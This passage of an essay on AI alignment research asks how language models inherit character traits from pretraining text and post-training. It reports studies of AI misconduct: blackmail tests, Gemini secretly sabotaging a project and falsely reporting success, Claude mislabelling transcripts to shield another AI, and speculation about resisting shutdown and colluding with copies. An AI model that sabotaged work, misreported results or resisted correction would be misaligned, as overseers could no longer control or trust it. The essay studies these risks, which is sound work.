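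Option order probably can't explain the whole gap. To turn a score of 31% into 45%, it would have to decide about 74% of the answers, since 0.74 × 50% + 0.26 × 31% ≈ 45%. The model would then choose the first option about 87% of the time, but for most prompts the base models chose it 40–60% of the time.

The filter also removed much more than stories about evil machines. It removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, including technical writing about machine learning and news about the ethics of military AI. So the result doesn't show whether fiction, warnings from safety researchers or something else caused the effect.

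Adding good examples lowered the misalignment rate by 36 percentage points on the covered questions and 34 on the textbook questions, a much larger effect than removing bad examples. The textbook questions only test whether the effect generalizes to similar material, because the same model wrote both sets and they have the same format and similar subjects. Broad personality traits such as agreeableness and anxiety hardly changed, which suggests the effect was fairly narrow.

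The results for documents about badly behaved AI fit less well with a simple self-fulfilling prophecy. These documents raised misalignment by only 6 points on the covered questions and not at all on the textbook ones. After post-training, the model that had been trained on them throughout pretraining behaved better than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later.

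The harm from documents about misbehaving AIs depended on when the model was trained on them. When Tice and colleagues added them only in the last tenth of base-model training or later, misalignment rose to 67–74%. After post-training it was still 42–43%, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text, so such documents can do lasting harm. Documents about well-behaved AIs remained effective even when added only at the very end.

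Fiction had surprisingly little effect in these experiments. Tice and colleagues rewrote classic novels to include kind AI characters, such as a cheerful and loyal AI companion for Huckleberry Finn. Models trained on these stories did much worse than those trained on documents about high-stakes decisions. Perhaps too much of the text was plot and scenery, or perhaps models of this size couldn't apply a fictional companion's behavior to a question about designing a successor. Kutasov and colleagues had better results with fiction, but they used stronger models and stories written around Claude's constitution.

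Better pretraining also didn't make models resistant to emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned on every dataset, and none was consistently less misaligned than the others. After the financial training, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AIs generated a response that a ruler of the world should impose absolute censorship.

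One possible reason is that fine-tuning on bad advice mostly activates concepts of reckless or malicious people, like the toxic persona in GPT-4o, and documents about AI don't change those concepts. Or the fine-tuning may have been strong enough to override whatever the models had learned about how AIs behave. The models were also small by current standards, and Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per kind of pretraining.

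### Writing the assistant into pretraining

Documents about well-behaved AIs describe the assistant from the outside. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) instead added comments in the assistant's own voice to the pretraining data. They took about 10% of the documents, half of them harmful and half benign by token count, and had a language model write a short first-person comment for each, judging the text by a written constitution. Each comment followed the same marker that would later introduce the assistant's answers in conversation.

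Minder and colleagues' largest models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. Some were trained on the comments throughout pretraining and others only near the end. The models then went through identical post-training and were tested on moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must choose between reporting them and keeping the drug available. The models trained on the comments from the start chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than ordinary models, and 19 points less often than models trained on them only near the end. They also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among their values, while the others favoured learning and creativity.

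With smaller models, the advantage of starting early was only about 4 points. Minder and colleagues take this as a sign that early training matters more as models grow, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Their finding also differs from that of Tice and colleagues, who got most of the benefit from late documents. But for resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), late comments worked at least as well as early ones in Minder and colleagues' study too.

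The inserted character affected the assistant only if post-training connected the two. On the moral dilemmas, the comments helped when the post-training answers were written in the same style, but most of the benefit disappeared with standard answers. In a preliminary study of the smaller models, Minder, Jiao and colleagues (2026) had found that the comments increased resistance to jailbreaks when both phases used the same marker, but not when the markers differed. In the full study, using the same marker in post-training mattered much less.

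Minder and colleagues also tested whether the assistant inherited anything directly from the pretraining character. They removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then asked the models questions that called for that article. A model trained without the comments never cited the missing article. Models that had read the comments from the start still cited such articles 21% as often as they did after complete post-training, so they must have learned of them in pretraining.

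Minder and colleagues' experiment shows that a developer can add a character to pretraining and later draw on it for the assistant. They also conclude that post-training can't install values that a model didn't learn in pretraining, but this goes too far. They tried only one kind of post-training, which used sample answers, on fairly small models. They measured values by the probabilities the models gave to preset options, because the models often hedged or refused when answering freely.

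### After the blackmail tests

Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the original blackmail test. The company has used the new training methods on every model from Opus 4.5 onwards, but it made many other changes too, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better stories about AI. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on situations resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in less familiar situations.

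Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for new failures in simulated workplaces. In one simulation, a model works on a project to remove another AI's internal representations of introspection. The model has objected that the other AI would no longer be able to say it withdraws its consent, and the project leader has overruled the objection. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the project in 19 of 20 trials, 11 of them secretly. In one trial, it replaced the crucial data with zeros and reported that the run had succeeded.

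Only one of the other 11 models interfered secretly, and only once. Several Claude models stopped or altered the work without permission but told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 20 trials and the newer Opus 4.8 in 5.

Claude models were less open in another test, in which they graded transcripts of an AI refusing its operator's instructions. The AI had objected to causing distress in other AIs or to helping with mass surveillance. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the instructions said that developers would use transcripts with this label to discourage such behaviour in future models. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time. When the instructions said that transcripts labelled "compliant" would be used this way instead, it gave the wrong label 17% of the time. With a stricter definition of compliance, it usually declined to give either label.

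These models act more like employees who break the rules for a cause than like Hal, but such employees are also familiar characters in human writing. Gemini's secret sabotage on behalf of another AI might also come partly from fiction about machines, but Lynch and colleagues did not trace any of the behaviour to training text.

Their results are also a poor guide to how often such failures happen. They searched for failures and adjusted the simulations to particular models, so a low rate for another model may only mean that they hadn't found a situation that would make it fail. Gemini said in 12 of its 20 trials that the situation might be a test. It secretly sabotaged the project in 7 of those 12 trials and in 4 of the other 8.

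## Can a model inherit good values from human concepts of goodness?

Human writing describes decent people as well as villains, and in far more detail than any set of training examples. If training a model on insecure code can also make it malicious, training it on a few kinds of good behaviour might make it honest and fair in situations that nobody thought to cover. A developer would only have to train the model toward a concept of a good person that it already had, and the model would acquire the virtues linked to that concept without the developer having to list each one.

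### Pointing to a concept

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth made an early version of this argument in *Alignment By Default* (2020). A perfect simulation of every molecule in a person would contain that person's values, but nobody would know where in the simulation to look. The hard part is picking the values out, which Wentworth calls pointing to them. Real networks can't track every molecule, so they rely on summaries that keep only what matters at a distance. Wentworth calls these natural abstractions. "Tree" is one, although an actual tree is a mess of biological detail, and some networks have a single neuron or direction that responds to trees. Wentworth put the chance that networks trained to predict the world would represent human values in a similarly simple way at about 70%. (He later said that he had meant the things people care about, and that he was less sure about the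 values themselves.)

The next step is to get later training to use this representation. Data about what people want are never perfect, because raters sometimes prefer persuasive wrong answers. A network can score well on such data by using its concept of human values, but it can score even better by working out what the raters reward. Wentworth hoped for data good enough to favour using the concept but too noisy for the network to work out what the raters reward, and he admitted that such data might not exist. If the network did have a simple representation of values, he gave this step a 10–20% chance of working, which makes the overall chance about 10% (0.7 × 0.15 ≈ 0.1). He thought the most likely failure was a system that only appeared to do what people wanted.

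Language models have made the first step look easier than it did in 2020, since they plainly have detailed concepts of honesty and kindness. The second step is still difficult, because human writing also contains many flatterers and people who behave well only while someone is watching. When raters can check an answer, a decent assistant and one that aims only for approval will give the same answer, so training on that answer can't distinguish them.

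Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, gave the classic opposing argument in *Value is Fragile* (2009), which holds that a future worth having requires "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are roughly the standards by which people improve their morals. Suppose a powerful mind had every human value except the dislike of repetition. It might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Another mind might want the feelings of discovery and friendship without caring whether it had discovered anything or had any friends. Both minds would have nearly all human values, yet people would regard the futures they made as worthless.

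Wentworth did not deny that values are complicated, and told his readers to start with Yudkowsky's essay. Much of the disagreement is about what target training has to point to. Yudkowsky's target is everything people value, in enough detail that a very powerful system could use it to remake the future. Wentworth thought that a network might already contain that target. The persona selection model suggests a more modest target, a character like the decent people in human writing. Those people keep promises and help their neighbours, but none of them has ever had the power to remake the future, so a model could resemble them closely and still be a poor guide to what an all-powerful system should do.

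The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), written shortly before he joined Anthropic, that nobody should build such a system. He accepts that slightly wrong values would probably lead to a worthless world if a system pursued them hard enough. He would rather build AIs that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to seize power. These refusals don't require a perfect copy of human values, just as an image classifier can be reliable without agreeing with people about every picture. But he thinks strange motives would be harder to predict in new situations.

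Carlsmith also sees a difference between evolution and AI training that favours the hopeful argument. Natural selection could not have made people care directly about spreading their genes, because until recently they had no concept of genetic fitness. A language model learns what "honesty" and "harmlessness" mean early in its training, so these concepts are available when developers begin to shape its goals. Carlsmith thinks this makes it more likely that the model's goals will be built from them, though a model can understand a concept without caring about it.

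After GPT-4 appeared in 2023, people asked whether its good grasp of moral constraints should have changed the minds of Yudkowsky and his colleagues. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* discusses that question and cautions that Yudkowsky and his colleagues never claimed AIs would fail to understand human values. GPT-4's answers suggest that a usable description of those values is easier to obtain than many people expected. They don't show what goals a more powerful system would have. The best evidence on that comes from training models to behave well in one area and testing them in others.

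### From harassment to weapons

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, tested whether good behaviour spreads the way bad behaviour does. They first trained Mistral-7B to be helpful and never refuse a request. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 92% of 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test.

Del Pinal and colleagues wrote four constitutions of ten articles each. Under the consequentialist one, an act's merit depends on its results, while the deontological one sets out duties that apply whatever the results. The virtuous one adapts Aristotle's account of good character, and the subordinate one leaves the choice of all goals to humans. A larger model criticised a small model's harmful answers and rewrote them to fit each constitution. The researchers then fine-tuned the small model on 500 of the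 rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones.

The 500 answers covered many kinds of harm in the broad version of this training, and only harassment or only illegal acts in the narrow versions. The researchers removed any harassment example that also involved weapons, and any example of an illegal act that also involved misinformation, so they could test the models on something missing from their training. The table gives the share of harmful answers.

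| Constitution | All harms, after broad training | Chemical and biological harms, after training on harassment | Misinformation, after training on illegal acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 92% | 98% | 91% |
| Consequentialist | 8% | 32% | 24% |
| Deontological | 6% | 37% | 15% |
| Virtuous | 4% | 44% | 13% |
| Subordinate | 16% | 44% | 29% |

Every constitution led to large improvements on the category missing from training. But the constitution that worked best with broad training did not always generalize best from narrow training. The virtuous model was the safest after broad training, but after training on harassment alone, it was no better than the subordinate model at refusing chemical and biological requests. The subordinate model probably did worst overall because its constitution tells it to accept the user's guidance, and these users asked for harmful things.

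The models had learned something more specific than a habit of refusing anything suspicious. That habit alone could have produced their low rates of harm on HarmBench, where a model can get a perfect score by refusing every request. Del Pinal and colleagues asked the models whether they would endorse 360 statements, most of them about ethics. The consequentialist model trained on harassment requests took the utilitarian side on 84% of the statements about utilitarianism and the deontological side on 32% of those about deontology. The figures were 35% and 96% for the deontological model trained on the same requests, and 61% and 63% for the original model.

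None of the training examples asked about moral theory, but the rewritten answers probably contained some of each constitution's reasoning and vocabulary. A model that has learned to talk about duty also may not act on it. The results for virtue ethics are less informative because the original model already agreed with 93% of those statements.

### Rewarding good behaviour

OpenAI tried something similar with reinforcement learning on a much more capable model. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about irreversible harm, and corrigibility, which means staying open to correction and shutdown. A language model wrote realistic conversations in twelve fields that called for these traits, along with criteria for judging the answers. In one, a user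 is about to publish an article on turmeric for Crohn's disease and can't find a study that the assistant cited earlier. In a good answer, the assistant withdraws the claim and sticks to what the user can check.

These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data. A comparison model received the same amount of training on standard data alone. The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 tests that the researchers had not built for this purpose, by an average of 9.1 percentage points. Its scores were statistically significantly higher on 30 tests and lower on three. On the 16 tests that used data from real users, the average gain was only 3.6 points.

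In another run, the 5% contained only conversations about health. The resulting model did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests that had nothing to do with health. On programming tasks with no honest solution, for example, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. When Jagadeesh and colleagues instead left out all the health and science conversations, the model still gave better answers about health.

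When the researchers rewarded the traits, the model improved significantly on seven of ten tests. When they used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, it did not improve significantly on any, so the conversations alone did not cause the improvement. This is good evidence that a model can learn to behave well in one field and then do so in others.

Some of the gain came from the trained model refusing more often, as the refusal rate on the alignment tests rose from 13% to 24%. Jagadeesh and colleagues repeated the comparison on 20 tests using only questions that both models had answered, and the trained model still did better on 19 of them, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of the 20 tests measured the traits that the researchers had trained. On the other thirteen, the average gain was about 0.06, with almost no gain on tests of scheming and deceptive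 reasoning.

The experiment also doesn't establish that training a model in one virtue improves it in others. The training on health conversations rewarded good behaviour in general, so it tested whether that behaviour spreads from one subject to another. Researchers could test whether one virtue leads to others by rewarding only truthfulness and then measuring fairness. Jagadeesh and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment tests and found that models that did well on one test tended to do slightly better on others, with an average correlation of 0.11. That is more than chance would produce, but much less than we would expect if all the tests measured a single quality of goodness.

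Good behaviour also became harder to undo with a prompt. When a prompt told the models to give bad medical guidance, the comparison model's average score on health tests fell from 0.40 to 0.14, while the trained model's fell from 0.46 to 0.34. A prompt that encouraged careful guidance helped both models equally, so the trained model still responded to prompts.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. On two health tests, scores fell by an average of 0.33 for a model with no reinforcement learning and 0.26 for the model trained on the traits. On three broader tests of alignment, they fell by 0.36 and 0.10. The model trained on the traits therefore learned much of the bad advice, but its other behaviour worsened less than the comparison model's. Tice and colleagues had found no such protection in models pretrained on text about well-behaved AIs. But Jagadeesh and colleagues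 point out that any long period of reinforcement learning might have given the same protection, because their comparison model had received none.

### Shutdown, copies and unpaid work

Even if training does point to a decent person, human ideas of decency developed among beings with one body, one life and a continuous memory. An assistant can run as thousands of copies and may remember nothing once a conversation ends. Its developer can retrain it or switch it off, and it works without pay or consent. Marks and colleagues note that few fictional characters are comfortable with being turned off or modified, can coordinate with many copies of themselves, or don't mind lacking a lasting memory. A model that predicts how the assistant would feel about these things has to rely on the nearest human equivalents, so its predictions could be wrong.

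The nearest human equivalent of shutdown is death. Most people think it is acceptable to lie to a murderer to save one's own life. If a model represents shutdown as death, its concept of a decent person may permit deception to prevent it. Retraining has a similar problem. Carlsmith points out that people resist attempts to change their values, which they think of as brainwashing. Marks and colleagues predict that an assistant that prefers not to answer harmful requests will also prefer not to be retrained to answer them. A developer would welcome that preference if someone had stolen the model, but not if the developer was trying to correct a mistake in its values.

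Human loyalty could also cause problems if a model inherits it. People hesitate to report a brother or a close friend to the authorities, and stories often present this as admirable. A developer who uses one copy of a model to check another's work needs the checking copy to report any misconduct without hesitation. If the model represents its copies as family, or as itself, the same loyalty would undermine the check.

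Marks and colleagues also worry about resentment. If the assistant's character includes the belief that humans have forced it to do menial work, the model may predict that the assistant resents them and wants revenge, and the assistant might then sabotage its developer. This depends on how the model predicts someone in the assistant's position would feel, not on whether the assistant is conscious. Marks and colleagues present this as a possibility, not an observed result.

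In a person, fear of death would explain the blackmail in Anthropic's tests, and solidarity would explain Gemini's secret sabotage on behalf of another AI. But nobody has shown that either behaviour came from these concepts.

In the OpenAI study by Jagadeesh and colleagues, corrigibility had the comparison model's lowest score among the seven traits tested directly, at 0.26, while the other six averaged 0.44. We would expect this if human writing has few characters who accept shutdown calmly. But the questions for that trait may have been harder, and the next lowest score was for being open about one's assumptions and uncertainty, even though human writing has plenty of scientists who do this. Training on the traits also raised corrigibility by 0.20, the average gain for all seven, so any lack of human examples did not make it especially hard to teach.

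Resisting shutdown would not necessarily lead to catastrophe. People resist death and brainwashing, and they don't share all of one another's values, but as Carlsmith notes, they aren't trying to wipe out humanity. He treats resembling a human and accepting correction as separate properties, so an AI with very strange motives might let its developers switch it off, and a thoroughly human one might fight back.

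### Writing a new kind of character

If human writing lacks the right character, developers can write one. Marks and colleagues recommend adding fiction and other descriptions of AIs with the missing traits to the training data. They regard Anthropic's constitution for Claude as partly an attempt to create such a character, which post-training then draws out. In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail, which suggests that this approach can work.

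The inference account suggests why descriptions might succeed where sample answers fail. Suppose that a base model gives an 80% probability to an assistant that secretly resents its work and 20% to one that is content. (These numbers are invented.) Both would say "I'm happy to help", because the resentful one has reason to hide its feelings. If they say it with equal probability, then

P(content | answer) = 0.2*q* / (0.2*q* + 0.8*q*) = 0.2,

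where *q* is that probability. However many such answers the model learns from, it still expects resentment. Marks and colleagues warn of a related problem, in which a model trained to deny that the assistant deserves moral consideration represents it as lying. A story that describes a contented assistant's private thoughts could raise the 20% itself.

Critics can reply that the new character will also consist of human concepts. A writer who wants an AI to be at peace with shutdown will probably compare it to sleep, retirement or a monk's acceptance of death, and each comparison has its own associations. For example, the virtuous constitution by Del Pinal and colleagues adapts Aristotle to an AI. Under its article on self-respect, the assistant should not will its own shutdown "as an act of humiliation". Under another article, it should resist being shaped by reward signals, which are one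 of the main tools a developer has for correcting it. Both rules follow from a human idea of dignity, and an assistant doesn't need either of them to be harmless.

The subordinate constitution has no such articles, but its source is Aristotle's account of the "natural slave", someone supposedly better off under a master. This may be the closest thing in classical philosophy to a being that serves willingly and has no aims of its own. Later writers mostly discuss the idea to condemn it, often alongside accounts of slaves who rebelled. A model that learned the character of a contented servant from this tradition might also learn to expect a revolt.

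So far this criticism applies only to what the constitutions say, because Del Pinal and colleagues did not test how their models responded to shutdown or retraining. They did ask about deference to authority, and they describe the virtuous models as the least willing to defer, but their figures don't clearly support this. The virtuous models took the deferential side on 45–53% of the relevant statements, below the original model's 57% but above the consequentialist models' 38–45%. The test had 60 statements, so these differences amount to a handful of answers.

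Human concepts can also combine into something new, much as a bat's wing has the same bones as a human hand but is suited to flight. Authors invent characters unlike anyone they have met, and readers can still understand them. To make an assistant that is decent and accepts shutdown, training would have to keep most of the associations that come with the human concept of decency while weakening a few, such as the one between being switched off and being killed.

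Developers could also change the assistant's situation to suit the concept. Marks and colleagues suggest developers might agree not to use AIs in ways that no plausible character would accept. This would make resentment less likely without requiring a character who is content with anything.

### Virtues with vices attached

Kind people may flatter, loyal people may cover up for their friends, and principled people can be self-righteous. A model that learned its concept of a good person from human writing probably learned to associate these virtues with these faults. For instance, when Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened the concept "loving" in Claude, the model became more sycophantic.

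Self-righteousness may be the most dangerous of these faults, because people who are sure they are right sometimes feel entitled to deceive others. In tests by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview gave wrong labels that protected an AI that had refused instructions on ethical grounds. A person who falsified records to protect a conscientious objector might be proud of it. The model's behaviour is consistent with this kind of self-righteousness, though Lynch and colleagues did not establish why it gave the wrong labels.

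Some ethical theories come close to recommending this fault. Under the deontological constitution, an agent must keep its own moral agency "untainted" even if this allows others to do more wrong. The virtuous one puts the assistant's own excellence first and treats helping people as a chance to exercise it. Philosophers have defended both positions, but a user who needed help might find either one self-absorbed.

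In Jagadeesh and colleagues' experiments, training on good traits raised the refusal rate in everyday conversations from 1.5% to 2.7%. Refusals are still rare, and some may be justified. The researchers also warn that training that makes a good character hard to remove could also make a bad one hard to remove. They tested whether their model resisted training on harmful advice, but not whether a developer could still train out a fault in its character, such as a tendency to lecture users or to deceive them for their own good.

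## Are inherited constraints as hard to escape in networks as in animals?

How easily a developer could train out such a fault depends on what keeps the inherited trait in place. The giraffe's laryngeal nerve keeps its detour partly because much else depends on the arteries in its way, and partly because every generation on the way to a direct nerve would have to survive and breed. Language model developers have options that animal breeders don't.

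### What keeps an old structure in place

Most training uses gradient descent. For each weight *α* in the network, the algorithm works out how the error *C* would change if that weight changed slightly. It then moves the weight a small distance in the direction that reduces the error:

*α*(new) = *α* − *γ* × d*C*/d*α*,

where *γ* sets the size of the step. It does this for every weight at once, so a single step can make coordinated changes all over the network that would take an animal many separate mutations. A model that is useless halfway through training does no harm, because only the finished version has to work. A network also faces few all-or-nothing choices like whether a nerve passes in front of an artery or behind it, since one pathway can fade while another grows. This flexibility can frustrate developers too. When Nadaf stopped the weights from changing along the directions for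 a reckless speaker, the model became misaligned anyway.

However, gradient descent has no more foresight than natural selection. Each step starts from the network's current weights and reduces the error only slightly, so training will often adapt an old solution even if a better one exists.

Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, argue that machine learning resembles mid-20th-century evolutionary theory, which explained adaptation as a slow statistical shift in a population's genes and paid little attention to how bodies develop. They also describe a weakness that animals mostly lack. A network that learns a new task tends to lose an old one unless its training data still include examples of the old one. The network has room for both tasks, since it can learn them together, but training on the new data alone doesn't penalize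 errors on the old task.

An animal's old structures are better protected than a network's. A mutation that disrupts the arch arteries also disrupts the blood supply to the head, arms and lungs, so selection removes it whatever else the animal is adapting to. In a network, an old structure is safe only if performance on the current training data depends on it or if training on those data hardly affects it. Post-training data consist largely of human language, so performance on them depends on much of what pretraining built. The link between cheating and malice may survive if few post-training examples involve either, because training would then do little to change it.

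Developers can also go back to an earlier stage of a model's training. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes work in which Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to copies of a model saved partway through pretraining. This improved reasoning even in copies saved quite early. Developers can even edit the text a model learns from, as Tice and colleagues did when they removed discussion of AI. Doing the same for the giraffe would require altering its fishlike ancestors and repeating the evolution that followed.

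Editing the training text doesn't always remove inherited traits, because models also inherit from older chatbots, through conversations with them and articles about them that end up in the pretraining text. Marks and colleagues think this already affects the characters that assistants play, and that it may gradually build up a concept of an AI assistant that later models use. A developer who trains a habit out of one model could therefore find it again in the next.

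Most of what a model inherits is probably a bias in Braendle and colleagues' sense, not a strict constraint. But a bias can still be hard to overcome, and researchers have measured this difficulty in a very small network.

### Addition, subtraction and multiplication

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, taught small networks to add on a clock with 31 hours, where 20 + 15 = 4. Each network had two layers of 256 neurons. Once it could add, they trained the whole network on subtraction or multiplication and counted the epochs, or passes through the training data, until it answered 90% of unfamiliar problems correctly. They tested two kinds of addition network. In the first, a minority of the neurons contributed little. The second was trained with an altered method that spread the computation over nearly all the neurons.

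| Starting point | Epochs to learn subtraction | Epochs to learn multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier training | 1,410 | 1,200 |
| Addition, concentrated in fewer neurons | 640 | 1,800 |
| Addition, spread over nearly all neurons | 1,540 | 1,940 |

Knowing how to add could more than halve the time needed to learn subtraction, because both operations can use the same representation of numbers. The networks treat each number *a* as an angle on a circle, *θ*ₐ = 2π*ka*/31, for a few values of the frequency *k*. To add two numbers, a network combines their angles:

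cos(*θ*ₐ + *θ*ᵦ) = cos *θ*ₐ cos *θ*ᵦ − sin *θ*ₐ sin *θ*ᵦ.

For subtraction, only the sign in the middle changes:

cos(*θ*ₐ − *θ*ᵦ) = cos *θ*ₐ cos *θ*ᵦ + sin *θ*ₐ sin *θ*ᵦ.

Multiplication requires a different circle. On a 31-hour clock, every number from 1 to 30 is a power of 3, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. For example, 5 is 3²⁰ and 6 is 3²⁵, so 5 and 6 are adjacent on the addition circle but five steps apart on the multiplication circle. The frequencies learned for addition therefore don't help. All the addition networks that Sager and colleagues tried, including some between the two in the table, took 1,800–2,020 epochs to learn multiplication, 50–68% longer than a new network. Presumably training had to undo some of the old arrangement first.

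The benefit for subtraction also depended on spare capacity. About 84 of the 256 neurons in the concentrated network's first layer did almost nothing. When the researchers removed such neurons, the network could still add, but it needed 1,204 epochs to learn subtraction instead of 652. (These figures differ slightly from the table because they come from separate runs.) Similarly, Wimsatt and Schank expected duplicated parts of an animal to vary more freely, because the original can keep performing the old function.

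In another experiment, Sager and colleagues took a network that had already learned addition and changed the training method so that every neuron in the first layer received a learning signal of the same size. Within 300 epochs, the share of the layer involved in addition had grown, by their measure, from about 60% to more than 95%, while accuracy stayed above 98%. So training can redistribute even a fully learned skill among neurons without a period of failure.

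Inheritance changed how much training these networks needed, but it didn't prevent them from learning. Their task was also easier than an assistant's would be, because they didn't have to keep the ability to add. A developer who wants to remove one trait from an assistant usually wants to keep nearly everything else.

### What post-training adds

Post-training could also make an inheritance matter less by adding new concepts beside the old ones. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, looked for such additions in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. They used a crosscoder, which learns a single dictionary of features for the base and chat models. Each feature has one direction per model. If the base model's direction has length zero, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model.

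The original version of this method overcounted new features. It penalised long directions, so it could shrink the base model's direction to zero even when the base model used the feature a little. It could also list a concept as new when the base model represented it with a different combination of features. Minder and colleagues found that at least one of these problems affected most of the supposedly new features, and they developed a version that largely avoided both.

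Some features still appeared only in the chat model, though according to Marks and colleagues they made up less than 1% of the total. Several concerned refusal, each with its own triggers, such as requests for dangerous instructions or remarks based on stereotypes. Others responded when a user stated something false or asked about the model's own experiences. One of these was more than three times as active for a question about when the model had been scared as for one about when people are scared. About 40% of the new features responded mainly to the markers that separate the user's words from the model's.

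These features made up less than 1% of the total but had a large effect on what the model wrote. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activity, added the 1,588 features most specific to the chat model, and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. This closed half of the gap between the two models' predictions for the first few words of an answer, which often determine whether the model refuses. The next 1,588 features closed only 6% of the gap.

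Minder and colleagues' method can't distinguish a concept that post-training created from an old one that now responds to different things. Over whole answers, the model activity that the dictionary missed mattered at least as much as the activity it captured. The 1% figure is therefore a poor measure of how much post-training adds, especially in large models, since they studied only the middle layer of a small one.

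Training can also give an assistant new traits without drawing on any familiar character. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models fine-tuned only on third-person stories about people. The assistant picked up some of the characters' habits, including arbitrary ones such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated trigger. Pretraining text is unlikely to have contained a type of person who does this. This counts against the idea that post-training only selects among existing characters, though the assistant still acquired the habits from characters it resembled.

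### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether post-training mostly draws out what a base model can already do. Those who think it does would say that a base model can write good code but often writes mediocre code because much of its training text contains it, and that post-training makes the good code more frequent. The more of a model's machinery comes from pretraining, the better the persona selection model should describe it. Marks and colleagues see support for the idea that post-training draws out existing abilities in the trouble Guo and colleagues (2025) had teaching models rare encryption schemes, and evidence against it in the chess skill that small models gained in work by Donoway and colleagues (2025). But the chess models learned by fine-tuning, so their gains don't show that reinforcement learning can also create abilities.

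One way to tell the two apart is to measure how much information a model has to absorb. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define this as

EDL = Σ(*ℓ*ᵢ − *L*),

where *ℓ*ᵢ is how surprising the model finds the *i*th training answer just before learning from it, in bits, and *L* is how surprising the finished model finds a typical new answer. Suppose *L* is 0.2 bits. If a model's surprise is 2.2 bits for each of the first five answers and 0.2 after that, the total is 5 × 2 = 10 bits. If it instead falls steadily from 2.2 to 0.2 bits over 10,000 answers, the total is about 10,000 bits. In the first case, the model probably had the ability already.

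*Bits That Count* reports that drawing out an ability a model already has takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it a new one, and that a single example is sometimes enough to unlock much of the ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that adjusting as few as 10–100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. By this standard, the 120 or so examples of secure code that nearly eliminated GPT-4o's misalignment seem to have drawn out something the model already had.

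For reinforcement learning, researchers usually compare how many problems a model solves when it gets several tries. If its chance of solving a problem is *p* on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem in 2% of tries has about a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 tries. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the base model should catch up with the trained model when it gets enough tries.

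In several experiments, the base model caught up with its trained version when given enough tries. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that reinforcement learning helped Qwen3-14B solve 2.1 percentage points more problems on the first try and about 4.8 points more in 4–16 tries. In 64 tries, the trained model solved 63.3% of the problems and the base model solved 66.7%. If the test had 30 problems, as these figures suggest, the difference is a single problem. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 school maths problems that a small model got right only after training, and found that the base model could solve all of them within 64 tries. But the base model was right on 23.5% of individual tries, so it could already solve them fairly often. The same study found that 2,000 further steps of training raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, which it attributes partly to a modest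 real gain in reasoning.

The best evidence for new abilities comes from a larger model doing longer tasks. *KARL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train GLM 4.5 Air as an agent for working with knowledge sources. After three rounds of training, the model's best result in two attempts was better than the base model's best in sixteen. The trained model could also solve some problems it had never solved before. But the comparison stopped at sixteen attempts, and Qwen3-14B was also still ahead of its base model at that point.

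Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will complete the whole task about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises its reliability to 95% per step, it will succeed about once in 13. Training has only sharpened skills the model already had, but the model can now do a task it practically never completed before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) supports a similar account, in which reinforcement learning improves solvable parts of a task and so builds chains of reasoning that the base model lacked.

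However, being able to perform each step of a task isn't always enough for a model to learn the whole task through reinforcement learning. Qu trained three small models on artificial tasks that required combining simple operations. Some could perform every operation reliably but gained nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution for it to reward. Given a modest number of worked examples of such combinations, they improved substantially. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) likewise argues that rewards create abilities only when combined with something that brings new behaviour within reach, such as search, tools or new information.

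These studies measured abilities, but the same limit should apply to goals. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model sometimes produces, just as selection can act only on variants that occur. Training therefore starts from the characters a base model can play, but a long series of small changes could combine inherited motives into one that no character in the training text had.

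### Would more training wear the inheritance away?

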